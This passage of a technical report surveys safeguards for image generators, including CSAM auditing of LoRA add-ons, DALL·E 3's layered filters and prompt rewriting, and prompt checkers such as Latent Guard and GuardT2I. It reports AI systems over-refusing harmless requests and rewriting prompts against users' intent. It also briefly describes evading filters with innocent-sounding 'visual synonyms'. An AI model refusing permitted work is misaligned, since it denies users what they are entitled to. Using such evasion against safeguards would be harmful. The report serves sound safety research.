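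However, a closed service could get these benefits by removing adult sexual content instead, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2. Families, schools and advertisers often have legitimate reasons to want pictures of children, while most large services don't allow explicit pictures anyway. Creţu and colleagues did not test this option. Filtering sexual content has its own weaknesses, since some nudity remained in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the category is harder to define. It still seems the more sensible choice for a general-purpose product, because it removes much less of what users want.

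### Auditing a model without producing images

Whatever a developer removes from the training data, it needs to know whether the model can still produce CSAM. The usual way to check for a harmful ability is to prompt the model for such content and inspect the result, but in the United States, generating CSAM is illegal even for a safety test. Kale and colleagues explain that hotlines such as NCMEC can legally hold abuse images but not generate them. The police can legally do both, though they often lack the money or expertise to test models.

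Developers therefore test indirectly or not at all. Thorn suggests checking separately whether a model can generate adult sexual content and whether it can generate realistic children. If it does both well and is good at combining concepts, it can probably produce CSAM. The glasses experiments support this reasoning but can't show how reliable it is.

*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Boston University and Thorn, presents a more direct method called Gaussian probing. It tests whether a LoRA adaptor was made by fine-tuning a model on CSAM. LoRA adaptors are small add-ons that hold the changes made by fine-tuning. People share them on public platforms, and anyone can attach one to the original model.

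The auditor attaches the add-on to the model and feeds in random noise, with no prompt. As the model processes the noise, a program records the numbers inside the network at each step, but it never turns the result into a picture. In the simplest version, it then averages these numbers:

Φ(Δ) = (1 / mT) · Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(Δ, νⱼ)

Here Δ is the add-on, νⱼ is one of m samples of noise, and Hₜ is the list of internal numbers at step t of T. The average, Φ, is a fingerprint of how the add-on changes the model's behaviour. A classifier trained on the fingerprints of known add-ons labels new ones as harmless, adult or CSAM.

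The researchers first made their own add-ons, 1,000 from harmless pictures and 1,000 from adult ones, to check what the fingerprints reflected. For two of the three image models, the fingerprints separated harmless from adult add-ons well but could barely distinguish add-ons made from two different harmless datasets. This suggests that the method responds to the kind of content and not to quirks of a particular dataset. The method also remained accurate when the researchers disguised add-ons in one way, while a simpler method that uses the add-on's parameters directly became less accurate.

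For the main test, authorised organisations gave the researchers access to add-ons specialised for CSAM. The researchers did not possess the add-ons or handle any abuse images. The method identified all the add-ons.

| Image model | CSAM add-ons tested | CSAM add-ons identified | Lowest true recall consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 85% |
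| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | 92% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 74 | 74 | 96% |

The last column is calculated from the sample sizes and assumes that the add-ons were typical of those in circulation. Zewe's article for MIT, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, reports the result as 100% accuracy, but the figure is the recall on these small samples. Suriyakumar and colleagues more carefully describe their results as evidence that the groups can be separated, not as a claim of near-perfect detection in practice.

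The method also wrongly classified some harmless add-ons as CSAM, including 4.2% of those for FLUX.1 dev and fewer than 1% of those for the two older models. It flagged roughly 2% to 4% of the adult add-ons, though some of these may have been trained on abuse images. Users of Civitai, a large platform for sharing models, train hundreds of thousands of add-ons in a single month. If 100,000 harmless add-ons were audited, a 1% false positive rate would produce 1,000 wrong flags. Staff could not lawfully check a flag by generating pictures, so the platform would have to find another way to review it or accept losing some harmless add-ons.

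Even so, this is promising because it lets platforms screen uploads before anyone downloads them, and it targets fine-tuning, which Creţu and colleagues found to be the main weakness of data filtering. It can't screen add-ons that people exchange privately. Suriyakumar and colleagues also did not test for abilities that arise when users combine several add-ons, none of them trained on CSAM.

The method also cannot yet show whether a base model, before any fine-tuning, can combine children with sexual content. The researchers plan to study this next, but they expect it to be harder because base models are much larger and there are few labelled examples to learn from. Changing the law could allow a more direct test. *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that Stanford researchers recommend that Congress let technology companies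 test their models rigorously without fear of prosecution.

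## DALL·E 3 in 2023: blocklists, prompt classifiers and prompt rewriting

Even with carefully filtered training data, a model that can draw people and everyday scenes can still produce some pictures the developer doesn't want, so OpenAI also checked what users typed. DALL·E 2, opened to a limited group in April 2022, made no image if a filter found that the prompt or an uploaded picture might break the content policy, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page.

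The policy covered much more than sex and violence. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) reproduces a version that bans anything not "G-rated", the American film rating for all ages. It forbids nudity, violent acts and hateful symbols, but also protests, ballot boxes, obscene gestures and people with health problems. Taken literally, it rules out a picture of a nurse looking after a patient with flu. Refusing that request isn't strictly over-refusal, because OpenAI's rules forbid the picture, but the user still loses a harmless image. Broad bans are easier to enforce from text alone, since a prompt rarely shows whether a picture of a protest is for a school project or a false news story.

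Jang reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) that by May 2022 users had made more than three million images and OpenAI had improved its text filters. OpenAI flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations, or at most about one in 6,700 downloaded or shared images. This rate counts only violations that OpenAI noticed, among early users who could lose their accounts. It doesn't show what share of harmful prompts the filter blocked or how many harmless requests it refused.

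The diversity technique that OpenAI announced in July 2022 applied to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI didn't explain how it worked, but a New Scientist article listed in the AI Incident Database reports that researchers noticed DALL·E 2 apparently adding words such as "black" and "female" to prompts. In OpenAI's internal test, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique in place. With DALL·E 3, OpenAI made prompt rewriting a routine step.

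### One request through DALL·E 3

OpenAI built DALL·E 3 into ChatGPT in October 2023. The user writes to GPT-4, the language model then behind ChatGPT, and GPT-4 writes the prompt for the image model. OpenAI describes five safeguards for this process. Suppose a user asks for an image of a famous actor and some friends drinking a well-known brand of cola on a beach.

ChatGPT itself can refuse to write a prompt. It can use the whole conversation, including what the user said earlier about the purpose of the picture. OpenAI gave it rules for image requests in a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives in advance. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* describes these rules as unusually complex. ChatGPT might refuse the example because the actor is a real person, but language models don't follow instructions perfectly, so suppose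 it goes ahead.

A prompt classifier scores the messages between the user and ChatGPT for policy violations. It can catch a request that ChatGPT wrongly accepts, because it has only this one task and its score doesn't depend on ChatGPT's decision. The beach request contains nothing sexual, violent or hateful, so it probably passes.

The next step is a blocklist, which can catch a specific name that a classifier for broad categories may miss. Staff can add names to it without training a model. OpenAI based its lists on its work on DALL·E 2, its own search for risks and the results of early users. It also keeps a list of living artists, whose styles the service refuses to imitate. This step stops the request only if the actor's name is on a list.

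The earlier checks can only accept or refuse a request, but rewriting can change one that is acceptable apart from one detail. ChatGPT can replace the actor's name with a general description and the brand with "a bottle of cola", so the user gets a beach picture instead of a refusal. It can also describe the friends, whose appearance the user left open.

Only the output filter can detect that the person on the beach still looks like the actor, or that the scene is sexualised. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the blocklist applies to the user's prompt, the rewritten prompt or both, so the order of the middle steps may differ from this account.

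### Public figures

OpenAI had tried an early version of DALL·E 3 with a small number of users. Among more than 100,000 requests, it found about 3,500 images of public figures, or just under 2.6%. The model sometimes drew a celebrity in response to an abstract description that didn't ask for anyone in particular, and it could do so even after ChatGPT had removed a name. In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT replaced a basketball player's name with the player's profession. Removing the name can fail because the model may have learned to associate the player's face with the profession as well.

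OpenAI responded with ChatGPT refusals, a longer blocklist and an output classifier for public figures. It then tested the system on 500 artificial prompts asking for public figures. The early version had produced them in 2.5% of its images, and the launch version produced none. Even if all 500 prompts yielded an image, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%, and the limit is higher if the system refused many of the prompts and so produced fewer images.

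A second test used 500 prompts from the early trial that OpenAI had already found likely to produce public figures.

| Result at launch | Share of prompts | Approximate number |
|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% | 169 |
| The image system refused, for example through its output filter | 29.0% | 145 |
| Image without a public figure | 36.5% | 182 |
| Image with a public figure | 0.7% | 4 |

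The image system's later checks stopped 145 of the roughly 331 prompts that ChatGPT had let through. Of the images that reached the user, about one in 50 still showed a public figure. The test didn't measure how many refusals were necessary, and some of the 314 refused prompts might have produced harmless images. OpenAI gives no comparable result for the early version.

### Innocent words for a forbidden picture

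OpenAI's testers also found that users could describe a forbidden picture in innocent words, or what OpenAI calls visual synonyms. A filter that blocks the word "zebra", for instance, would miss a request for a horse with black and white stripes. Users could also identify public figures by description instead of by name. OpenAI concluded that it needed several layers of safeguards.

Adding a layer helps only if it catches harmful requests that the others miss. ChatGPT, the prompt classifier and the blocklist all check text, so a harmless-sounding description of a forbidden picture may pass all three. If each missed one harmful request in five and their misses were independent, only one harmful request in 125 would get through, but a shared weakness would raise that share. A fourth text check of the same kind would do little to help. The output filter is a more useful addition because it checks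 the picture itself.

When OpenAI trained an output filter for sexual and suggestive images, it found that a prompt can be an unreliable sign of whether an image is harmful. To save labour, the company first labelled a picture unsafe if a text classifier flagged its prompt. Some flagged prompts had produced harmless pictures, though, and these wrong labels made the filter less accurate. OpenAI then relabelled the pictures with an image-analysis service from Microsoft, after checking 1,024 of them by hand to choose a threshold.

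The filter also missed pictures in which only a small area was offensive. OpenAI made training examples of such pictures by pasting a sexual picture over a fifth of a harmless one. It made a matching set with harmless patches, so that the filter had to learn to recognize what the patch showed, not just detect a patch. The filter also scored three crops of each picture and kept the highest score. GLIDE's people filter had used three crops too, but averaged their features, which can dilute a small detail.

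| Version of the output filter | Recall, first test set | False positive rate, first test set | Recall, early-trial set | Recall, 64 hard images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Labels mainly from prompts | 88.9% | 22.3% | 73.5% | 1.6% |
| Better training settings and cleaner labels | 88.2% | 10.6% | 92.5% | 48.4% |
| Pasted examples added | 88.1% | 10.4% | 92.5% | 64.1% |
| Three crops added | 88.1% | 10.4% | 93.9% | 78.1% |

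On the hardest images, the filter went from catching 1 of 64 to catching 50 of the 64. Its false positive rate on the first test set halved, while its recall fell by less than one percentage point. OpenAI doesn't describe how it chose that test set, so the 10.4% false positive rate may be far from the share of ordinary pictures that the filter wrongly blocked.

A filter can also err in the other direction and reject a harmless request because it contains an alarming word. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025) examines 2,092 prompts that queer artists gave DALL·E 3, which rejected 401 of them, or 19%. In the researchers' statistical model, rejection was associated with words for violence, such as "knives" and "corpses", and with slang and slogans critical of the police, while a politer word for police officers was associated with acceptance. The researchers don't present this as a full audit,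 and a word that often appears in rejected prompts didn't necessarily cause the rejection. Still, the pattern suggests that the filter treated political criticism as a sign of harmful content.

A larger test with everyday subjects found far fewer refusals. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) submitted 8,960 prompts to DALL·E 3 in 15 languages and tried again when it refused. It never returned an image for 152 prompts (1.7%), which were disproportionately political prompts about non-Western or authoritarian countries. Retrying lowers the count, because DALL·E 3 can refuse a prompt once and accept it the next time, whereas an ordinary user may give up after the first refusal.

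### Harmless prompts that produced sexualised pictures

The early DALL·E 3 could draw a suggestive picture from a harmless prompt, such as one describing a person enjoying a picnic in a park. No prompt filter can solve this problem, because a filter strict enough to block such a prompt would block almost everything. The problem comes from what the model associates with ordinary words, especially words for women, and OpenAI had loosened its broad training-data filters for this model.

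OpenAI responded by using the output filter's classifier to guide the image model. When the filter detects a sexualised picture, the system resubmits the same prompt with a special setting, and the classifier steers the new picture away from sexual content as it forms. CLIP had guided pictures in much the same way in the GLIDE tests, but towards the prompt. The user may then receive an acceptable picture of a picnic instead of a refusal.

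At launch, DALL·E 3 still produced unintended or borderline sexual images for 0.7% of the prompts in a test set designed to provoke them. OpenAI describes this as a drop but doesn't give the earlier rate or the number of prompts, so the size of the improvement is unknown. OpenAI planned to keep adjusting the thresholds, since stronger steering can make pictures worse.

### How much to rewrite

To make the people in DALL·E 3's pictures more varied, OpenAI had ChatGPT add details to "ungrounded" prompts, its term for prompts that don't specify people's appearance. It compared several methods, including tuning the system prompt and passing ChatGPT's rewritten prompt to a second language model for further changes. The scores below combine several tasks that represent the behaviour OpenAI wanted.

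| Second rewriting step | Original system prompt | Tuned system prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned for the task | 71.1 | 77.1 |

OpenAI warns that these scores are meaningful only relative to each other, so 64.0 doesn't mean that 64% of prompts came out right. Adding a second rewriting step helped much more than tuning the system prompt. After fine-tuning, the older GPT-3.5 did about as well as GPT-4. OpenAI still released the version with only a tuned system prompt, which scored second-lowest of the six, because a second step made the service slower and more complex. OpenAI doesn't list the tasks behind the score, so it is unclear whether a version lost points for changing what the user meant.

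### What rewriting changes

OpenAI acknowledges that rewriting can alter a prompt's meaning, introduce its own biases and go against the user's preferences. Early versions changed prompts too much. In one example about a kingdom of tiny potato kings, the rewritten prompt placed a Filipino man and a freckled white woman among the potato citizens. Small additions can also change other parts of the image. When OpenAI added "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man in a park, the park changed too.

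*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured this drawback in an experiment with 1,893 people. Each participant saw a target picture and had at least ten attempts to reproduce it by writing prompts. The researchers randomly assigned participants to DALL·E 2, to DALL·E 3 with its usual hidden rewriting by GPT-4, or to DALL·E 3 with an instruction not to change the prompt. They used CLIP to measure how similar each result was to the target.

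Average similarity was 0.0164 higher for DALL·E 3 than for DALL·E 2 without the usual prompt rewriting, but only 0.0069 higher with it, so rewriting removed 58% of the newer model's advantage. Jahani and colleagues inspected the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning. Hidden rewriting also makes it harder for people who learn by trial and error to tell which words produced a picture.

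The differences were modest, with even the larger one only about a fifth of the normal spread in scores. The task also put rewriting at an unusual disadvantage, because any added detail was likely to move the picture away from the target. Someone who types three words and wants an attractive picture may like the additions. But designers and illustrators often have a particular picture in mind, so the experiment is fairly realistic for them.

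Rewriting can also introduce stereotypes, although OpenAI had used it partly to reduce bias. Urman and colleagues wrote 280 descriptions of everyday situations, such as a living room, and submitted each one with and without a named place, in a language of that place. They collected the rewritten prompts from DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's later GPT-Image-1.5, and scored the difference between the two versions as 1 minus their cosine similarity. Naming the United States changed the rewritten prompts least in all three systems, with average scores between 0.21 and 0.31, which suggests that the systems treat it as the default. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47 in DALL·E 3.

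A difference can be reasonable, since a living room in Finland may well look different from one in Texas. But for the Swiss and Nordic settings, at least one of the ten most distinctive added words appeared in 77% to 96% of prompts, whatever the subject. Prompts for Finland gained snow and birch trees even when they were about advertising or politics, and prompts for Egypt gained pyramids and sphinxes.

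Urman and colleagues tested whether the rewriting caused stereotyped pictures by giving original and rewritten prompts to two image models that do no rewriting. The rewritten prompts produced more stereotyped pictures, with kangaroos for Australia and cobblestones for Britain. For India, the original prompts also produced some stereotypes. The design is strong because each model generated pictures from both versions of the same request, but the test covered mainly English-speaking countries and used prompts from GPT-Image-1.5, so it is only indirect evidence about DALL·E 3.

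### Google's suspension of images of people

A misjudged adjustment for diversity can also make a picture factually wrong. In February 2024 Google suspended the generation of images of people in its Gemini app, three weeks after launching the feature. Critics, including Elon Musk, had complained about pictures that misrepresented the race of historical figures, according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024).

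Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range is clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

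Raghavan doesn't say whether Google rewrote prompts or changed the model. Either way, a rule that adds variety whenever the user hasn't specified race is bound to fail on historical subjects, because people who ask for a particular king or a medieval army seldom mention race when the subject already implies it. The rule OpenAI announced for DALL·E 2 has the same problem unless the system also checks the context.

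Google's later models still refused too many requests. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in image generation, reports that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, including 44.0% of those about race. Some of the refused prompts were neutral descriptions of a group. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for only 0.3% of requests. Ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals, since the test concentrates on sensitive subjects, but the gap between the two models suggests that refusal rates depend heavily on how each company sets its safeguards.

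## Latent Guard and later prompt checkers: judging the meaning of a prompt

A blocklist like the one in DALL·E 3 matches words regardless of meaning, so it misses synonyms and blocks harmless requests that contain a listed word. Adding words to the list catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless prompt that asked for an illustrated tutorial on setting off fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft. The phrase "destroy infrastructure" is alarming on its own, but here it refers only to structures in a game. DALL·E 3 and FLUX1.1-Pro, a closed-weight model from Black Forest Labs, refused the prompt, while Google's Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew the picture. Cheng and colleagues attribute such refusals partly to safeguards that react to sensitive words whatever the context.

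### How Latent Guard compares a prompt with a concept

*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) still checks prompts against a list, but it compares meanings instead of letters. It uses the numbers that the image model's own text encoder produces for each word of the prompt. Words with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers, so the checker can recognise a synonym that isn't on the list.

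Comparing a whole prompt directly with a listed concept works badly, because most words in the prompt have nothing to do with the concept. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small extra layer that picks out the relevant words. It uses cross-attention, a standard calculation in language models:

Q = W_Q z_c,  K = W_K z_p,  V = W_V z_p

h = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

z_c holds the encoder's numbers for the concept, and z_p holds those for the prompt. The three W's are tables of numbers set in training, and d is the length of the lists of numbers being compared. QKᵀ scores each word of the prompt for its relevance to the concept, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

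For example, the concept might be "murder" and the prompt "a man gets murdered". If the first three words score 0 and the last scores 3, the softmax gives "murdered" a weight of 0.87 and each of the others about 0.04, so the result, h, mostly represents "murdered". The layer does this 16 times in parallel with different tables and merges the results into one list of numbers for the prompt. Another small step produces a matching list for the concept. The layer has 1.3 million parameters, compared with 63 million in the text encoder, which stays unchanged.

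### Training on pairs of prompts

The layer has to learn to place a prompt close to any unwanted concept it contains and far from the others. Liu and colleagues had a language model write short harmful prompts around each concept, then rewrite each one without the harmful content. For example, "a man gets murdered" might become "a man gets kissed".

Training uses a contrastive loss, which rewards the layer for bringing matching items together and pushing the rest apart. For one concept c and its harmful prompt u, the usual form is

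L = −log { exp(s(c,u)/τ) / [exp(s(c,u)/τ) + Σₙ exp(s(c,n)/τ)] }

where s is the cosine similarity, n runs over the prompts that don't match, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the loss penalises near misses. The loss is small only when the concept is much closer to its own prompt than to all the others. With 64 concepts in each training step, every concept has 127 prompts to be pushed away from: 63 harmful ones about other concepts and 64 harmless ones. Training took about half an hour on one graphics card.

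The checker depended heavily on the harmless partners in its training data. Liu and colleagues measured the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one, where guessing would give 0.5. For harmful prompts that used synonyms, this chance was 0.914 with the full training and 0.607 without the harmless partners. Without a near-identical harmless sentence for comparison, training apparently did little to make the layer single out the word that made a prompt harmful.

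### The threshold and the list

When a user submits a prompt, the checker computes its distance from every concept on the operator's list and blocks the request if, for at least one concept c,

1 − cos(h_c, h_p,c) < γ

Here h_c is the list of numbers for the concept, h_p,c is the list for the prompt, weighted for that concept, and γ is the threshold. A small distance means a match, so raising γ blocks more prompts.

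An operator can add a concept without retraining. Liu and colleagues give the example of a newly elected president's name. The program runs the new word through the encoder and the trained layer once and stores the result. To allow a concept again, the operator deletes its entry. The checker performed almost exactly as well on 145 concepts that were not in its training data as on the 578 that were.

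The operator still has to think of the right concepts. On Unsafe Diffusion, a collection of prompts from another research group, accuracy fell from 79.4% with the full list to 60.0% with a random half of it. But every entry on the list is another chance of a false match. If each of 578 comparisons wrongly matched one harmless prompt in 10,000, and the errors were independent, the checker would block 5.6% of harmless prompts.

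### Results in 2024

Liu and colleagues built CoPro, a dataset of 723 concepts and 226,104 prompts, for training and testing. The table gives the share of prompts that each method classified correctly. CLIP similarity and BERTScore compared the prompt with the listed concepts using existing networks, without the extra layer. The seven-billion-parameter language model judged the prompt directly, without the list.

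| Method | Training concepts: exact word | Training concepts: synonym | New concepts: exact word | New concepts: synonym |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Word list | 80.5% | 54.9% | 89.5% | 48.2% |
| CLIP similarity | 62.8% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 57.2% |
| BERTScore | 63.2% | 54.9% | 73.9% | 59.4% |
| Language model | 74.7% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 75.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 82.4% |

Half the prompts in each test were harmful, so accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless prompts that pass:

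accuracy = ½ · recall + ½ · (1 − false positive rate)

An accuracy below 50% therefore means that when harmful prompts used synonyms, the word list flagged them slightly less often than harmless ones. The word list did best of all on the exact words of the new concepts, so it is still an easy way to block a specific term.

Latent Guard's 82.4% could mean a recall of 80% with a false positive rate of 15%, and that many false positives would annoy users of a public service. Real prompts could also be harder to judge than CoPro's. The language model that wrote CoPro's harmless prompts was told to make them very positive, so they are easier to tell from harmful ones than a teacher's request for a picture of a battle would be.

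Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier on the same data to label prompts as safe or unsafe. It scored 73.7% on Unsafe Diffusion, where Latent Guard scored 79.4%, and 65.4% on a mixture of I2P prompts and harmless captions, where Latent Guard scored 70.1%. Checking for specific concepts seems to work somewhat better on unfamiliar prompts than learning one general idea of harm.

Latent Guard took about a millisecond to check a prompt against 578 concepts. In the slowest test, which used lists of up to 3,000 concepts, it took about 35 milliseconds. The language model took 383 milliseconds.

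### GuardT2I: turning the numbers back into words

Latent Guard can show which concept a prompt matched, but not how it processed the rest of the prompt. In *GuardT2I*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to turn the encoder's numbers back into readable text. They used ten million captions and kept the sexual ones so that the model would learn the words needed to describe unsafe requests.

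GuardT2I then searches the reconstructed text for 25 forbidden words and measures how similar the reconstruction is to what the user typed. A harmless prompt usually comes back almost unchanged. If the reconstruction is very different, the image model may be about to draw something the user's wording doesn't show, so GuardT2I blocks the request. Staff can read the reconstruction to see why GuardT2I blocked a request.

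The similarity check accounts for most of GuardT2I's performance. On I2P, the word search alone was barely better than guessing, with a 52% chance of ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one. The similarity check alone reached 92%, and adding the word search hardly changed that. This points to a weakness in the design, because a plainly worded harmful request should also come back unchanged, and then only the word search, with its 25 words, can stop it. Yang and colleagues suggest that operators worried about switching can run GuardT2I alongside an existing filter, which would help here.

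At a threshold that caught 95% of harmful prompts, GuardT2I wrongly flagged an average of 19% of harmless ones across six test collections. On I2P the rate was 35%, compared with 59% for OpenAI's text-moderation service at the time. Rare technical terms caused some of the false alarms, because the language model couldn't reproduce them. GuardT2I also let through a request for a fake news picture of a famous politician, whose name was not among the 25 words.

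A check took 0.059 seconds, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 17.8 seconds to generate an image. The check can run during generation, so it doesn't delay acceptable requests.

### A less favourable test in 2026

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, compared these checkers by setting each one's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of 300 ordinary harmless prompts, then measuring recall. They also measured false positives on 1,600 of the OVERT prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

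| Checker | Recall on I2P: nudity | Recall on I2P: violence | False positive rate on OVERT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary text classifier | 10.9% | 20.5% | 38.4% |
| Latent Guard | 24.7% | 20.8% | 14.2% |
| GuardT2I | 54.7% | 16.8% | 26.1% |
| New check during generation | 95.1% | 85.7% | 8.3% |

Latent Guard missed about three quarters of the nudity prompts and four fifths of the violent ones. Across all eight test collections, several made up of prompts written to evade safeguards, Latent Guard's recall averaged 48% for nudity and 38% for violence, while GuardT2I's averaged 62% and 21%.

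These figures look far worse than the 2024 accuracies, partly because a 5% limit on false positives is strict. I2P is also an awkward test for any prompt filter, since many of its prompts don't ask for the unwanted content outright.

Li and colleagues' own new check, in the last row, avoids this problem by running after the picture has begun to form. Guidance already has the network process each step with and without the prompt. At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, the program records how the prompt changes the numbers inside the network, and a simple classifier evaluates the differences. The check falls between a prompt filter and an output filter. Stopping a bad request took 8.2 seconds, compared with 21.2 seconds for a complete picture, so it saves computing time but is much slower than a check on the text.

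The researchers compared their own method with its rivals and tested only nudity and violence. An operator also needs a separate classifier for each image model and each kind of content. Still, a gap this large suggests that the prompt's text alone leaves out much of what determines whether a picture will be unsafe.

### InGuard and the current open-weight models

Newer image models often use a full language model as their text encoder, which gives a prompt checker much more information than CLIP did. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026), from Alibaba, averages such an encoder's numbers over the whole prompt and passes the result to a small classifier. The classifier grades the prompt from 0 to 5 for pornography and for gore, and also checks for five cartoon characters that the operator doesn't want copied.

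Based on the grades, InGuard blocks the worst prompts and lets harmless ones through. For those in between, it alters the encoder's numbers to weaken the unwanted concept, much as prompt rewriting alters the words. A further check examines the picture about halfway through generation.

To get realistic test prompts, the researchers had a model describe pictures collected from the internet, in English and Chinese. They tested 10,000 prompts on five open-weight models. The recall and false positive columns below are for the prompt classifier alone, and the last two are for the whole system.

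| Image model | Recall | False positive rate | Safe outcomes without InGuard | Safe outcomes with InGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 98.8% | 6.6% | 51.0% | 98.2% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 96.8% | 5.0% | 47.7% | 98.8% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 95.1% | 4.9% | 44.3% | 97.9% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 97.7% | 4.9% | 56.7% | 98.6% |
| InternVL-U | 95.1% | 3.8% | 48.2% | 98.2% |

Two separate text classifiers had somewhat lower recall on the same prompts, between 93% and 98%, and false positive rates of 8.0% and 13.1%. Using the image model's own encoder therefore mainly reduced false positives. InGuard as a whole blocked or noticeably changed 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for a conventional pair of prompt and output filters.

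The recall is much higher than in the test by Li and colleagues, but the two can't be compared directly. Wang and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on prompts produced by the same process, which describe the unwanted content fairly openly. About a quarter of the test prompts named one of the five cartoon characters, and the researchers counted a recognisable SpongeBob as unsafe, so the figures without InGuard overstate how often these models produce harmful pictures in the ordinary sense. The researchers also counted a blocked request as a safe outcome.

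The classifier also flagged between 35% and 47% of the requests that would have produced a safe image without any safeguard. This is consistent with the low false positive rates, which count only harmless prompts. Image models often fail to draw the risky content a prompt describes, and a check on the text can't predict when that will happen.

InGuard doesn't cover hateful or deceptive pictures. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five safety filters on 14 risk categories, including illegal activities and political content, and found that none covered all 14.

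### Measuring over-refusal

Until 2025 there was no large public test of how often image systems refuse harmless requests. Cheng and colleagues then built OVERT, which has 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm. For seven of the categories, they took harmless questions that chatbots tend to refuse and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turn them into requests for pictures. For the other two, violence and discrimination, the existing questions were too mild, so Gemini wrote the prompts from instructions.

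Gemini then removed prompts it classified as harmful. People checked 100 prompts per category and agreed with Gemini on more than 92% of those it had classified as harmless. Finally, the researchers ran each prompt eight times through Chameleon, an open model from Meta, and kept those it refused often enough. Because this selects for difficult cases, refusal rates on OVERT are far higher than ordinary users would see.

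The researchers also had Gemini write harmful counterparts to a smaller set of 1,800 harmless prompts, and 1,785 remained after checking. They tested four image models, including DALL·E 3 through both ChatGPT and the developer interface. They counted a response as safe if the system refused or returned an image that a panel of three AI models judged harmless.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
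|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with an image checker | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3, developer interface | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro, strictest setting | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. Systems that responded more safely to harmful prompts also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

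The trade-off is weaker than this correlation suggests. The researchers' chart plots each system once for each of four broad kinds of content, so the correlation seems to reflect differences between these categories as well as between systems. For the five overall averages in the table, the rank correlation is only 0.7. The developer version of DALL·E 3 was safer than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1-Pro and also refused fewer harmless prompts. Cheng and colleagues credit its more advanced text filter. A better filter can therefore reduce both kinds of error at once.

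A worse filter can also refuse more prompts of both kinds, harmful and harmless. On illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT and FLUX1.1-Pro both refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. DALL·E 3 refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, while FLUX1.1-Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%.

Rewriting the harmless prompts reduced refusals but often changed what the user had asked for. Human reviewers found that the rewrites kept the original meaning of 66% of the prompts about sexual content and 44% of those about illegal activities.

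All the systems in this test date from 2024 or earlier, but the problem persists. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital.

### Why a checker protects only where it is switched on

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large refused almost nothing in OVERT. The model itself has no way to refuse, so its few refusals came from a separate image checker that Cheng and colleagues had to switch on.

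Latent Guard, GuardT2I and InGuard all leave the image model's parameters unchanged. This makes them easy to add, since an operator doesn't have to retrain the model or accept worse pictures for harmless requests. But these checkers only judge whether a prompt is harmful, and the operator's software has to act on the result. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out that step, and the model will still generate images.

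With the same models and prompts, InGuard's results show that about 98% of outcomes were safe with the system on and about half were safe with it off. A company that hosts an open-weight model for the public can protect all its users this way, because they can reach the model only through the company's software.

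## ChatGPT image generation in 2025 and 2026: how much the prompt filter adds

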